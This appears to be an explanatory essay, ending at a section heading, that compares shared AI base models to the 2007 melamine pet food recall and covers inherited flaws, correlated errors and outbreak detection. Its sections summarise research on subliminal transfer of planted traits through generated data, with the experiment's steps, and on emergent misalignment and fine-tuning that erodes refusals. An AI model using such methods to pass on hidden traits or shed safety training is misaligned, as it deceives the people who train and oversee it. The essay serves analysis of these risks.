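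How the base was adapted mattered too. Probing, which leaves the base untouched and trains only a small final layer, led to more shared failures than fine-tuning did, for both images and text. For text, the team also tried a light form of fine-tuning that changes less than 0.1% of the base's parameters, and it produced about as few shared failures as changing all of them. The fraction of a model that a company has altered is therefore a poor guide to how many of the base's failures remain, including for a heavily retrained product such as Composer 2.

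### Refusals

Providers train their models to refuse some requests, and that training leaves a recognisable trace. Xu and Sheng (2026) measured this trace in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*. They gave a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones and recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction in the model's internal space that separates what it should refuse from what it should answer. They compared the directions of two models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

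Similarity to the base model was 0.68 to 0.93 for fine-tuned models, at least 0.97 for copies with rounded weights, and 0.67 to 0.79 for models that blend the weights of several others. Independently trained models averaged below 0.01. Xu and Sheng matched all 76 derived models in their main test to the right base. Pruned models, which have had part of their weights deleted, were much harder to trace, with a similarity of only about 0.3 to other models of the same family.

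This is strong evidence that something specific to the base model survives fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the product refuses the same requests. Even versions whose developers had deliberately removed the refusals kept a similarity of about 0.5. A product can keep the base model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests but act on it much less often.

DeepSeek's models show that an inherited flaw can appear more often in some versions than in others. Its R1 model avoids some politically sensitive subjects, and earlier research cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same behaviour in models distilled from R1 (smaller models trained on its answers). *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of the full R1 through DeepSeek's own service, which gave an error or an empty reply on only 12 of 646 sensitive topics.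 Another team had seen a much higher rate in the distilled versions, so a buyer who counted refusals in one version would be misled about the others. Refusals are also only part of the behaviour, because the full model left sensitive material out of answers that it did give.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Many companies now use one model to write training examples for another, which gives a flaw a second route into a product. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a strange form of this, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

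1. Give a "teacher" model a system prompt that tells it to love cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Throw away any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often answers "cat", although it was never given the teacher's system prompt and its new training data contains no words about animals. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for why this should depend on a shared base model. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, training it to imitate the teacher on anything tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, which can also give it other traits of the teacher.

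Most later experiments also show that the base matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests in both directions between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated families. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favored cats named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill, too, transferred poorly between different bases. The teacher had learned to count letters in words. A student with the same base improved by 16.8 percentage points after training on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, and accuracy reached 59.8% in a variant of the experiment. A student from a different base, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, and a control version that had learned from an untrained teacher scored 9.3%.

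A preference can also pass from teacher to student without a shared base, though. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models that differ only in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted a transfer when a student's preference was stronger than in every comparison student. When teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points in the probability of naming the preferred animal. When starting weights and data order both differed, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The 19% rate is well above chance, but the gain is usually too small to matter.

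The effect is also fragile, because one line in a system prompt can hide a trait that is in the weights. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With that same prompt, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. This fell to 13.0% with an empty prompt, not far above the original 8.9%, and to 0.9% with a prompt that called the model Qwen.

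Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA, a cheap and popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the original weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. After training on about 25,800 number lists, a student with their smallest LoRA addition named cats 87% of the time, compared with only 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But penalties that keep the student close to its starting weights also strengthened the effect, and full fine-tuning could produce it given far more data. Tang and colleagues also saw it without LoRA. Feng and colleagues seem to have the stronger case, and their result is awkward for downstream companies, because a company on a tight budget might choose a small LoRA addition.

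A preference for cats is harmless, and so far the evidence comes from traits researchers planted on purpose. Still, the evidence suggests that a company can't rely on reading its training examples to catch such traits if a model with the same base wrote them. Examples from an unrelated model carry less of this risk, but they can still pass on a preference through their wording. Feng and colleagues note that ordinary prose has passed preferences between model families, apparently because faint traces of the preference survived the filtering.

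### Faults that start downstream

A company that fine-tunes a sound model can make it worse, even with harmless data, whereas a supermarket couldn't poison Menu Foods' pet food by putting its own label on the can.

The damage from fine-tuning is usually to safety training. *SafeGene* (2026) covers models from five families, fine-tuned for four ordinary tasks, on which their accuracy averaged 90%. But the share of harmful test requests that got a harmful answer rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. *NeST* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 44.5% to 53.8%, across ten fine-tuned models. These averages come from tests designed to get past refusals, so the rates would be much lower for normal customers. Both papers promote a remedy, which is some reason to choose settings where the damage is visible, but their results are similar in direction and roughly in size.

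Emergent misalignment is a more surprising fault, in which a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow field misbehaves in unrelated fields. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became broadly misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from weakened refusals, which make a model comply with more harmful requests. A misaligned model can behave badly even when nobody has asked it to.

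Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who tried to reproduce the effect in 12 open-weight models and found that only two, both among the largest, became misaligned consistently. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues did reproduce it, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training examples and that an apparently quick cure mostly disappeared once they controlled for answer length. So the effect is real, but a company that fine-tunes a model on a few bad examples won't necessarily see it.

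The base model seems to have a part in these faults too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how it would score afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares separately fine-tuned models and reports that three of the five internal components most involved in the misbehaviour were the same in all of them. If that holds generally, products built on the same base model might inherit a weakness that shows only after fine-tuning. Two unconnected companies could then bring out the same fault with different data, and each would have good reason to think it had caused the problem alone.

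Testing the base model can't rule out such faults. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that every open-weight release carry a notice that its safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to derived models and that developers of those models should run new tests.

### Which flaws carry over most reliably

Flaws from pretraining are generally the most persistent. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested this with 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They made each request 30 times and called the model biased if it gave the same answer at least 20 times. They then tested the same choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called the bias deep if the answer mostly stayed the same, and shallow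 otherwise. One version of the open model Olmo 3 chose the monarch butterfly every time when asked directly and in 93% of the everyday situations. When choosing a random number, it gave 42 in 73% of direct requests but 13% of everyday situations.

Olmo's developers released the model as it stood after each stage of training, so Vo and colleagues could see when the biases arose. Deep biases affected 9.8% of requests after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of training. Shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 38.9%, so the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant added about four fifths of the final figure. A flaw that produces the same answer in many settings is therefore more likely to come from pretraining, and more likely to appear in products with very different prompts.

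Vo and colleagues also report that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones. Further fine-tuning cut deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3, but deep biases were rarer to begin with. If the starting rates were the 10.8% and 25.0% that the team measured in the same version of Olmo, both fell by about two fifths. Their test of improved prompts, which cut the rates by 1.6 and 5.8 points, is more convincing. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) supports the broader point by showing that a correction computed for base versions of Llama and Mistral also worked on their fine-tuned versions, presumably because fine-tuning had left the bias where it was.

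Gaps in the training data should carry over at least as reliably. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains why with a simple model. If a group makes up a share p of the population, a random sample of n people includes none of its members with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group that makes up one in a thousand people and a sample of a thousand, that is about 37%. Training again on the same sample won't help, because it contains nothing about the group. A brand's fine-tuning would fill such a gap only if its own data covered the missing group.

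Traits that come from later training, such as manners and refusals, carry over less predictably. They reach every brand that rents the model or copies it unchanged, but a prompt can amplify or suppress them, and fine-tuning can weaken them. Bias in a narrow classifier with plenty of its own training data depends least on the base model, if the results with RoBERTa still hold for larger models.

Faults in a provider's serving software don't travel with the model's weights. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) notes that political restrictions in the serving software affect only the provider's own service, while those in the weights go with every copy. The same is true of safeguards. If a provider hides a flaw with a filter on its own service and also publishes the weights, its customers may never see the flaw, but every company that downloads the model gets it without the filter.

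## Is one shared supplier riskier than several?

Suppose that 100 products each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If they fail independently, the chance that none fails in a given year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one fails in about 63% of years. Now suppose that all 100 run on one base model and fail only when it fails, again with a 1% chance a year. Then no product fails in 99% of years, and all 100 fail at once in the other 1%.

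| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Years with at least one failure | 63% | 1% |
| Years with five or more failures | 0.3% | 1% |
| Years in which all 100 fail | practically none | 1% |
| Average number of failures a year | 1 | 1 |

On average, the same number of products fail either way, so sharing a supplier is riskier only if a failure does more damage when other products fail with it. It does more damage when customers have no substitute. In 2007 most pet owners had one, since about 99% of the pet food on sale was not under recall. It also does more damage when one person depends on several of the products. If one bank's software wrongly rejects an applicant, they can apply to a second bank, but this won't help if the second bank's software makes the same mistake.

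On the other hand, a shared model gives everyone a single place to inspect and repair. If 100 developers each spend $1 million a year on testing, one developer with the same total budget could spend $100 million testing one model. If that cut the yearly risk of failure from 1% to 0.5%, the average number of failures would halve. But this benefit depends on whether the developer actually spends the money and can repair the faults it finds.

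Most real products fall between the two columns. A flaw in a base model shows up in some products but not others, and each brand can add its own faults.

### How a better algorithm can leave both firms worse off

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm works properly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved this for a simple hiring market. Two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest applicant still available on its ranking. A firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it.

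In this example with invented numbers, two firms rank three applicants, of whom only Ana is good. Each firm's own ranking puts her first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%, and the two firms' errors are independent. The algorithm puts her first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

If both firms use their own rankings, the first to choose hires Ana 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm judges the two remaining people afresh and picks her 70% of the time, so one of the firms hires her in 60% + 40% × 0.7 = 88% of cases. If both use the algorithm, the first firm hires her 70% of the time. But when it doesn't, the second firm has to take the next name on the same faulty list. That name is Ana only half the time, so one of the firms hires her in 70% + 30% × 0.5 = 85% of cases.

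| Rankings used | Firm A hires Ana | Firm B hires Ana | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| A uses the algorithm, B its own | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

A does better with the algorithm whatever B does. If B doesn't use it, A gets 50.5% with it and 44% without it. If B does use it, A gets 42.5% with it and 40.5% without it. The same is true for B, so both adopt it and each gets 42.5%, less than the 44% each would get if neither used it.

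Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses later must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard one, the first condition never holds and sharing does no harm.

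The loss is usually small. In the example with Ana, it occurs only if the algorithm puts her first between about 67% and 76% of the time. Below that range the firms wouldn't both adopt it, and above it they both gain. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases, sharing reduced the value of the firms' hires by about 4%, and in a case with three firms the average value fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to "not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare. The theorem is a good reason not to judge a shared system only by how well it works for one customer, though it gives little reason to expect disaster.

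### The case for a single algorithm

Raghavan has since co-written a thorough defence of monoculture with the philosopher Brian Hedden, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). It begins with the most common objection, that an applicant whom the one algorithm rejects has nowhere else to go. Hedden and Raghavan answer that firms have a roughly fixed number of jobs to fill. Once the first firm has hired its favourite, the next must hire the runner-up on the same list, and so on. The number of people left without a job is therefore the same whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

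Separate algorithms don't guarantee anyone a job either. If each firm has one post and a different favourite, an applicant whom every firm ranks second may never get a job. With three applicants, two jobs and no information about the algorithms, each applicant has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether the firms share an algorithm or use separate ones. A single algorithm might be biased against a group, but several algorithms can also leave the whole group jobless, even if none of them ranks its members last.

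They also doubt that human managers or separate algorithms are as diverse as critics assume. Managers share biases, such as overrating attractive applicants and underrating those with foreign accents, and separate algorithms often learn from overlapping data. A single algorithm is at least easier to check for discrimination, because the hiring results follow directly from one ranking.

Their most original argument is that a single algorithm can pool what many firms know. In a simulated market with 1,000 applicants, they averaged all the firms' separate estimates into one shared score. Firms that used this score hired the best applicants. Firms with separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did worst.

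Hedden and Raghavan concede that pooling may be impractical, since somebody would have to collect every employer's information. They also concede that a system learning from its own results may give up on a good option after an unlucky start, a weakness they think critics have mostly overlooked. They prove that, in a simple model with two options and enough time, users who all share information are more likely to miss the better option than users split into separate groups.

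The best reply to Hedden and Raghavan's main argument is that it works only for things that people compete for. When one applicant is rejected, another gets the job. But if a hundred AI assistants give the same wrong dose of a medicine, no other users get a better dose as a result. Contaminated pet food likewise harmed some pets without benefiting others. Hedden and Raghavan largely accept this limit, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

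Even in hiring, sharing a model can change how many applicants get nothing when firms are giving out interviews, because one person can get several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If all 20 used the same model, the same quarter would get every interview and 75% would get none. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get none. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. Hedden and Raghavan would answer that an interview is worth little unless it leads to a job, which is fair if the only concern is who gets hired.

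Pooling is also a weaker defence against defects than against ordinary noise, because averaging removes errors that differ between estimates but leaves those they share. And pooling creates one new system that every employer depends on.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California is testing how far one vendor's tools amount to one shared decision-maker. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's personnel software, some of which sorts job applications. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports the claim of the plaintiff, Mobley, that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. If he is right, applying to another employer gave him much less of a second chance than it seemed to.

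In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that in June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company. Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this "odd", since it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every other state and country.

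*Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the latest filings, dated 10 November 2026. Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it said would include millions of applicants. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also says that the three disputed features came from two companies, were trained on different data, and work only as each customer enables and configures them. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a hearing on the age collective is set for 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

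If Workday's description is accurate, it is a serious answer to the charge of monoculture, because thousands of employers with different settings might reject quite different people even though they use the same company's software. But different settings don't rule out a common fault, just as different system prompts don't remove a flaw from a base model. Testing for one would require comparing how the same applicants fared with many employers, which Workday is much better placed to do than any applicant or single customer.

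### Would a second supplier have helped in 2007?

A pet owner who stopped buying Menu's products in March 2007 could easily have bought the same gluten again. Hill's, Purina and the two other manufacturers that Henderson named had their own plants, but they had also received ChemNutra's gluten. Switching manufacturers protected the owner only if the new manufacturer had a different source.

Menu's other sources of gluten were clean, which limited the contamination to part of its output. But the melamine came in through ChemNutra, a supplier Menu had added. If each supplier has a 1% chance of sending a bad load in a year, a company with five suppliers has a 4.9% chance of receiving at least one. With several suppliers, bad loads are more frequent, but each affects a smaller share of what the company makes, as in the table at the start.

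Even a different ingredient from a different exporter wasn't always safe. In April the importer Wilbur-Ellis found a bag labelled "melamine" in a shipment of rice protein from another Chinese company, Binzhou Futian. Natural Balance, a brand that had used the rice protein, recalled foods that contained no wheat gluten. By the end of the month, the FDA had tested 85 samples of rice protein and products made with it, and found melamine in 27.

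The two supply chains relied on the same weak test. Menu's specification required gluten to be at least 75% protein, which Henderson called typical for both human and animal food. Any seller of plant protein could cheat on the usual nitrogen test with the same cheap chemical, so a manufacturer that bought wheat gluten from one company and rice protein from another could be deceived by both in the same way.

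AI providers have more in common than these exporters did. They train their models on much of the same public text, and many also use text generated by other models. Traits can pass between models through generated text, though the experiments on subliminal learning found only weak effects between unrelated base models.

Whether a second model helps depends on where the fault comes from. A fault in one provider's servers or serving software shouldn't affect another provider, unless both rent the same cloud company's machines. Cohen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of learned fault. If a model fails on someone because of chance events during training, such as its random starting weights, each extra version trained on the same data can steeply reduce the chance that every version fails. If the person belongs to a group that is missing from the data, only more data will help. For a group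 that makes up one in a thousand people, a random sample must include about 4,600 people to bring the chance of missing the group below 1%.

### How often do different providers' models make the same mistake?

Kim and colleagues compared models on two collections of multiple-choice results. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong options at random. In the second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

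Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but in the first collection accuracy mattered more than the company. Sharing a company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more. A buyer trying to avoid shared errors would naturally choose the best models from two rival companies, but those models may still make many of the same mistakes.

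Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Palmyra X V3 is an earlier model than Palmyra X5, whose one-word answers matched those of Alibaba's Qwen. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3. A company that had bought from both Google and Writer for safety would have gained almost no protection on these questions.

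A later study, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and some small open-weight models. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, Chen calculated that this should happen on only 2.3%. So a buyer who checks suppliers two at a time may underestimate how often all of them fail together. The estimate is rough, though, because it rests on only 17 problems, and a few of those might have a wrong answer key.

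Chen also measured how much switching providers helps. Among 15 models on a mixed set of questions, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.53 when both came from the same provider and 0.46 when they came from different providers. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

Taking a vote among models doesn't reliably avoid the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Results for software are better. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which mixing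 models made programs more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent.

Some pairs of models share fewer mistakes than others, and the provider's name is a poor guide to which. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. If two models' answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they have patterns in common. The study corrected for the mix of characters each model uses, then measured how often each pair made the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests, on a scale where 0 is chance. The score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers hardly predicted the score (0.141 against 0.139). Choosing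 the second model well might halve the shared mistakes beyond chance, but even the least similar pairs stayed above chance.

### More agreement than what?

All these comparisons need a baseline, an estimate of how often two unconnected models would fail together. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and two unconnected models each get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. Each model is wrong on 40% of the questions overall, and multiplying those rates gives a baseline of 16% for both being wrong. But both are wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. An analyst who ignored difficulty would wrongly conclude that the models had a common flaw.

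Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this idea to the same two collections that Kim and colleagues used. (Garg is an author of both papers.) They estimated each question's difficulty with a method from the design of school exams, then measured how much agreement remained after accounting for it. Most of the apparent excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

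Their second experiment makes that result harder to interpret. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which are probably similar, the excess agreement almost vanished, but it returned as they added other companies' models. They estimated how hard each question was from the models themselves, so if every model has the same weakness, the questions it affects just look hard. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models in the first collection are nearly independent or so alike that the method can't detect the similarity.

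A single unusual model can also distort the pattern of shared errors in a group. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in 24 models' shared errors, apart from general ability, was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained without it.

The choice of baseline matters just as much for forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro compares with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, which looks like a shared bias. But the correlation is partly built into the measure. Two forecasters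 who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked independently, because they would make the same error on every event. The result also comes from old models.

Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch. Across 179 questions open both before and after the launch, the site's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence that the errors didn't spread.

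The baseline matters a great deal for deciding whether shared training data caused the failures, but much less for a company choosing a backup. In the example with easy and hard questions, the second model is wrong on 25 of the 40 questions that the first gets wrong, so switching to it would still leave customers with wrong answers to those 25, whatever the cause.

A company can count such cases itself by running both models on the same sample of its work. Suppose each fails on 40 of 1,000 cases. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on one or two. If they fail together on 20, the second model can correct at most half of the first one's failures. The count covers only the faults that those 1,000 cases trigger, so it could easily miss a rare fault common to both models.

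## How would a shared defect come to light?

When Menu Foods announced its recall on 16 March 2007, no laboratory had found anything wrong with the food. The company acted on about ten complaints, the deaths of some cats in a taste test, and the news that one of its customers was going to issue its own recall. The FDA could not identify melamine in the food for another two weeks.

A fault in a base model might well surface in much the same way, through scattered complaints that each have another plausible cause. The provider of a hosted model is better placed than Menu was to connect the complaints, because requests from many brands pass through its computers, but Anthropic still took weeks to do so in 2025. Nobody has a comparable view of requests to an open-weight model.

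### Three weeks at Menu Foods

Henderson gave the fullest chronology while defending his company against the charge that it had acted too slowly. Menu's toll-free number appeared on many of the private-label products it made, so owners who bought different brands could call the same company. The first two calls, on 22 and 28 February, were each about a sick cat. Menu contacted the vets, who said that both cats could have got at something harmful, such as antifreeze. Around 5 March a third caller reported a dead cat, and Menu heard of two more sick cats on 6 and 7 March.

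Five calls were weak evidence. Henderson estimated that about 12,500 cats die in the United States on an ordinary day.

The taste tests were harder to explain away. Pet food companies regularly offer animals two foods to see which they prefer, and Menu paid an outside firm to do this every quarter. On 6 March the firm reported that three cats on a panel of twenty had died and six were sick. All the cats were at least ten years old. They had been eating a competitor's food alongside Menu's, and had tested two other foods for another company the week before. Henderson lists six possible causes: any of the four foods, a hazard in the building, or an infection.

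A second panel of twenty cats was eating the same variety of food, which Menu had made at the same time, and those cats seemed healthy. Menu took this as a sign that its food was not the cause. That inference would have been sound only if bad food made every group of cats ill at about the same speed. By 9 March the firm had put down two cats from the second panel and four more from the first, bringing the deaths to nine of the forty cats. Nine others in the first panel were sick.

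Menu had meanwhile been looking for ingredients that the suspect foods had in common. ChemNutra's gluten was one of several, and Menu stopped using it on 6 March as a precaution. Three days later the list of shared ingredients was wheat gluten, plasma, glycine, taurine, digest (a flavouring), caramel colour and salt. Laboratories tested the food for heavy metals, antifreeze, vitamin D, mould toxins and several other known hazards. The tests found nothing wrong, but none of them could detect melamine.

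One complaint was misleading. Meijer, a chain of Midwestern grocery stores, passed on a report of a sick pet on 9 March, and Menu needed five days to reach the customer. The pet had eaten food from October, before Menu had any of ChemNutra's gluten, and the food later proved to contain no melamine. If Menu had considered only ingredients common to every complaint, it would have ruled out the gluten because of this one.

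### Iams recalls first

Iams, a brand whose flaked salmon cat food Menu made, had also been taking calls, and on 13 March it told Menu about three of them. One cat had died of kidney failure, one had vomited within fifteen minutes of eating and one had refused the food. The two companies shared what they knew the next day, and at 8.30 that evening Iams told Menu it would recall the cat food the Emporia plant had made for it since 17 December.

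On the morning of 15 March a woman with five dogs called Menu to report that one had died of kidney failure and the others were ill. Soon afterwards a testing facility reported sick dogs as well. That afternoon Menu told the FDA that it would recall both dog and cat food.

Henderson describes two careful companies reaching the same decision, and argues that any manufacturer could reasonably have kept investigating. That fairly describes the laboratory evidence. But Menu had known about the deaths in both panels since 9 March, and decided on a recall within a day of hearing from Iams. The reports about dogs arrived in the same interval, so nobody can say how much Iams' decision mattered. It must have mattered somewhat, because Menu would have found it awkward to keep selling similar food under other labels after Iams had withdrawn its own.

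Iams could not have diagnosed the fault, but it didn't need a diagnosis to act. Similarly, a company that sells an AI product can switch it off or move to another model on evidence that would not satisfy the model provider's engineers.

The complaints also led Menu to date the problem too late. Menu set the start of its recall period at 3 December because the food in the first complaint came from that week, but it had been using ChemNutra's gluten since 8 November. It added the missing weeks to the recall on 5 April.

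Other sources give different dates. *Can North American animal poison control center call data provide early warning* (Swirski, Pearl and colleagues, 2022) puts the first complaint to the company on 20 February. Press reports in March 2007, citing the FDA, gave the same date and added that on 27 February Menu began feeding tests in which seven of 40 to 50 animals died. The two-day difference matters little compared with whether the tests were routine, as Henderson maintained, or a response to the complaints. If they were a response, Menu suspected its food a week earlier than his account implies.

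### Would pooled records have raised the alarm sooner?

Each vet who treated poisoned cats saw only a few. Two groups of researchers later asked whether someone with access to records from many vets, or to phone calls from many owners, would have noticed the outbreak before Menu did.

Weng and colleagues used 4.9 million records of visits to more than 750 animal hospitals in 43 states, from July 2006 to May 2007. Their program checked each day's records for four signs of kidney poisoning: vomiting, loss of appetite, lethargy, and a high level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

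1. Calculate the share of that day's records that show the sign.
2. Calculate the same share for a baseline week about 90 days earlier.
3. Divide the first by the second. If 3% of cats had high creatinine on a day in January and 1.5% had it in the baseline week in October, the ratio is 2.
4. Repeat this for dogs and cats, for each of the four signs, and for four age groups as well as all ages together, which makes 40 ratios a day.
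5. Turn each ratio into a score from 0 to 26. The score is higher if there are more cases, if chance is a less likely explanation, and if the same thing is happening in other age groups, with other signs or on other days of the week.

The program processed the records in date order, using only the data that would have been available on each day. Alerts for creatinine began in early January, about ten weeks before the recall, and peaked in March. The other three signs were much less useful because most of their alerts peaked on or after 21 March, when the recall was already in the news and worried owners were taking their pets to the vet.

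False alarms would have been a nuisance. The program produced 2.2 serious alerts a day in the weeks before and after the outbreak, compared with 12.6 a day during it. About 86% of the false alerts came from vomiting, appetite and lethargy, so someone who watched only creatinine would have had roughly two false alerts a week. But in December 2006 nobody had a reason to watch only creatinine. Weng and colleagues picked their four signs from a pool of ten because they already knew the poison had damaged kidneys.

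Weng and colleagues also report what share of the alerts fell within the outbreak. The outbreak covered about 70% of the days they examined, so about 70% of alerts scattered at random would have fallen within it. The share for creatinine at all ages was 90% in dogs and 100% in cats, while the share for loss of appetite in dogs was 69%. The records cover only one winter, so they can't show whether creatinine goes up every January, though the researchers think this is unlikely.

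Swirski and colleagues used calls to an animal poison line run by the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, which received 61,741 calls from 2005 to 2007. They picked out relevant calls in three ways: by selecting those about pet food, those about kidney and urinary problems, or those that mentioned any of a long list of signs, including vomiting and weakness. For each selection, a program searched 2007 for the period when such calls were most unusually frequent compared with the rest of the year. They ran it with and without a correction for the time of year, on calls from owners, from vets and from both, and counted either households or animals, for a total of 36 searches.

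In the listed results, 16 of the 36 searches found a period of increased calls that began before the recall. Calls about pet food started to rise on 13 March, only three days before the recall. Six searches, all with the seasonal correction, found a rise beginning on 1 or 30 January. Others missed the outbreak. Without the correction, calls about kidney problems showed a cluster in the last two weeks of December 2007, long after the recall.

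Swirski and colleagues conclude that some of these methods might have given up to two months' warning. That seems generous, because their program had the whole year's calls to analyse, and a person could have recognised a cluster "beginning on 1 January" only later. In one such cluster, owners made 2,048 relevant calls between 1 January and 28 May, when 1,849 would have been normal. That 11% excess is clear in hindsight but would have been nearly invisible in the first fortnight. Swirski and colleagues left the rate of false alarms to later work.

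The two studies also differ on which signs were most useful. Specific signs worked best in the hospital records, while the long list of vague ones worked best in the phone calls, because an owner on the phone can report vomiting but can't measure creatinine. So a surveillance system has to suit the people who supply its data, and the right system is much easier to choose after the event. Both studies are good evidence that traces of the outbreak existed in January, but weaker evidence that anybody would have acted on them. Anyone alerted to the kidney problems would still have had to trace them to the food.

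### Pooling complaints about a model

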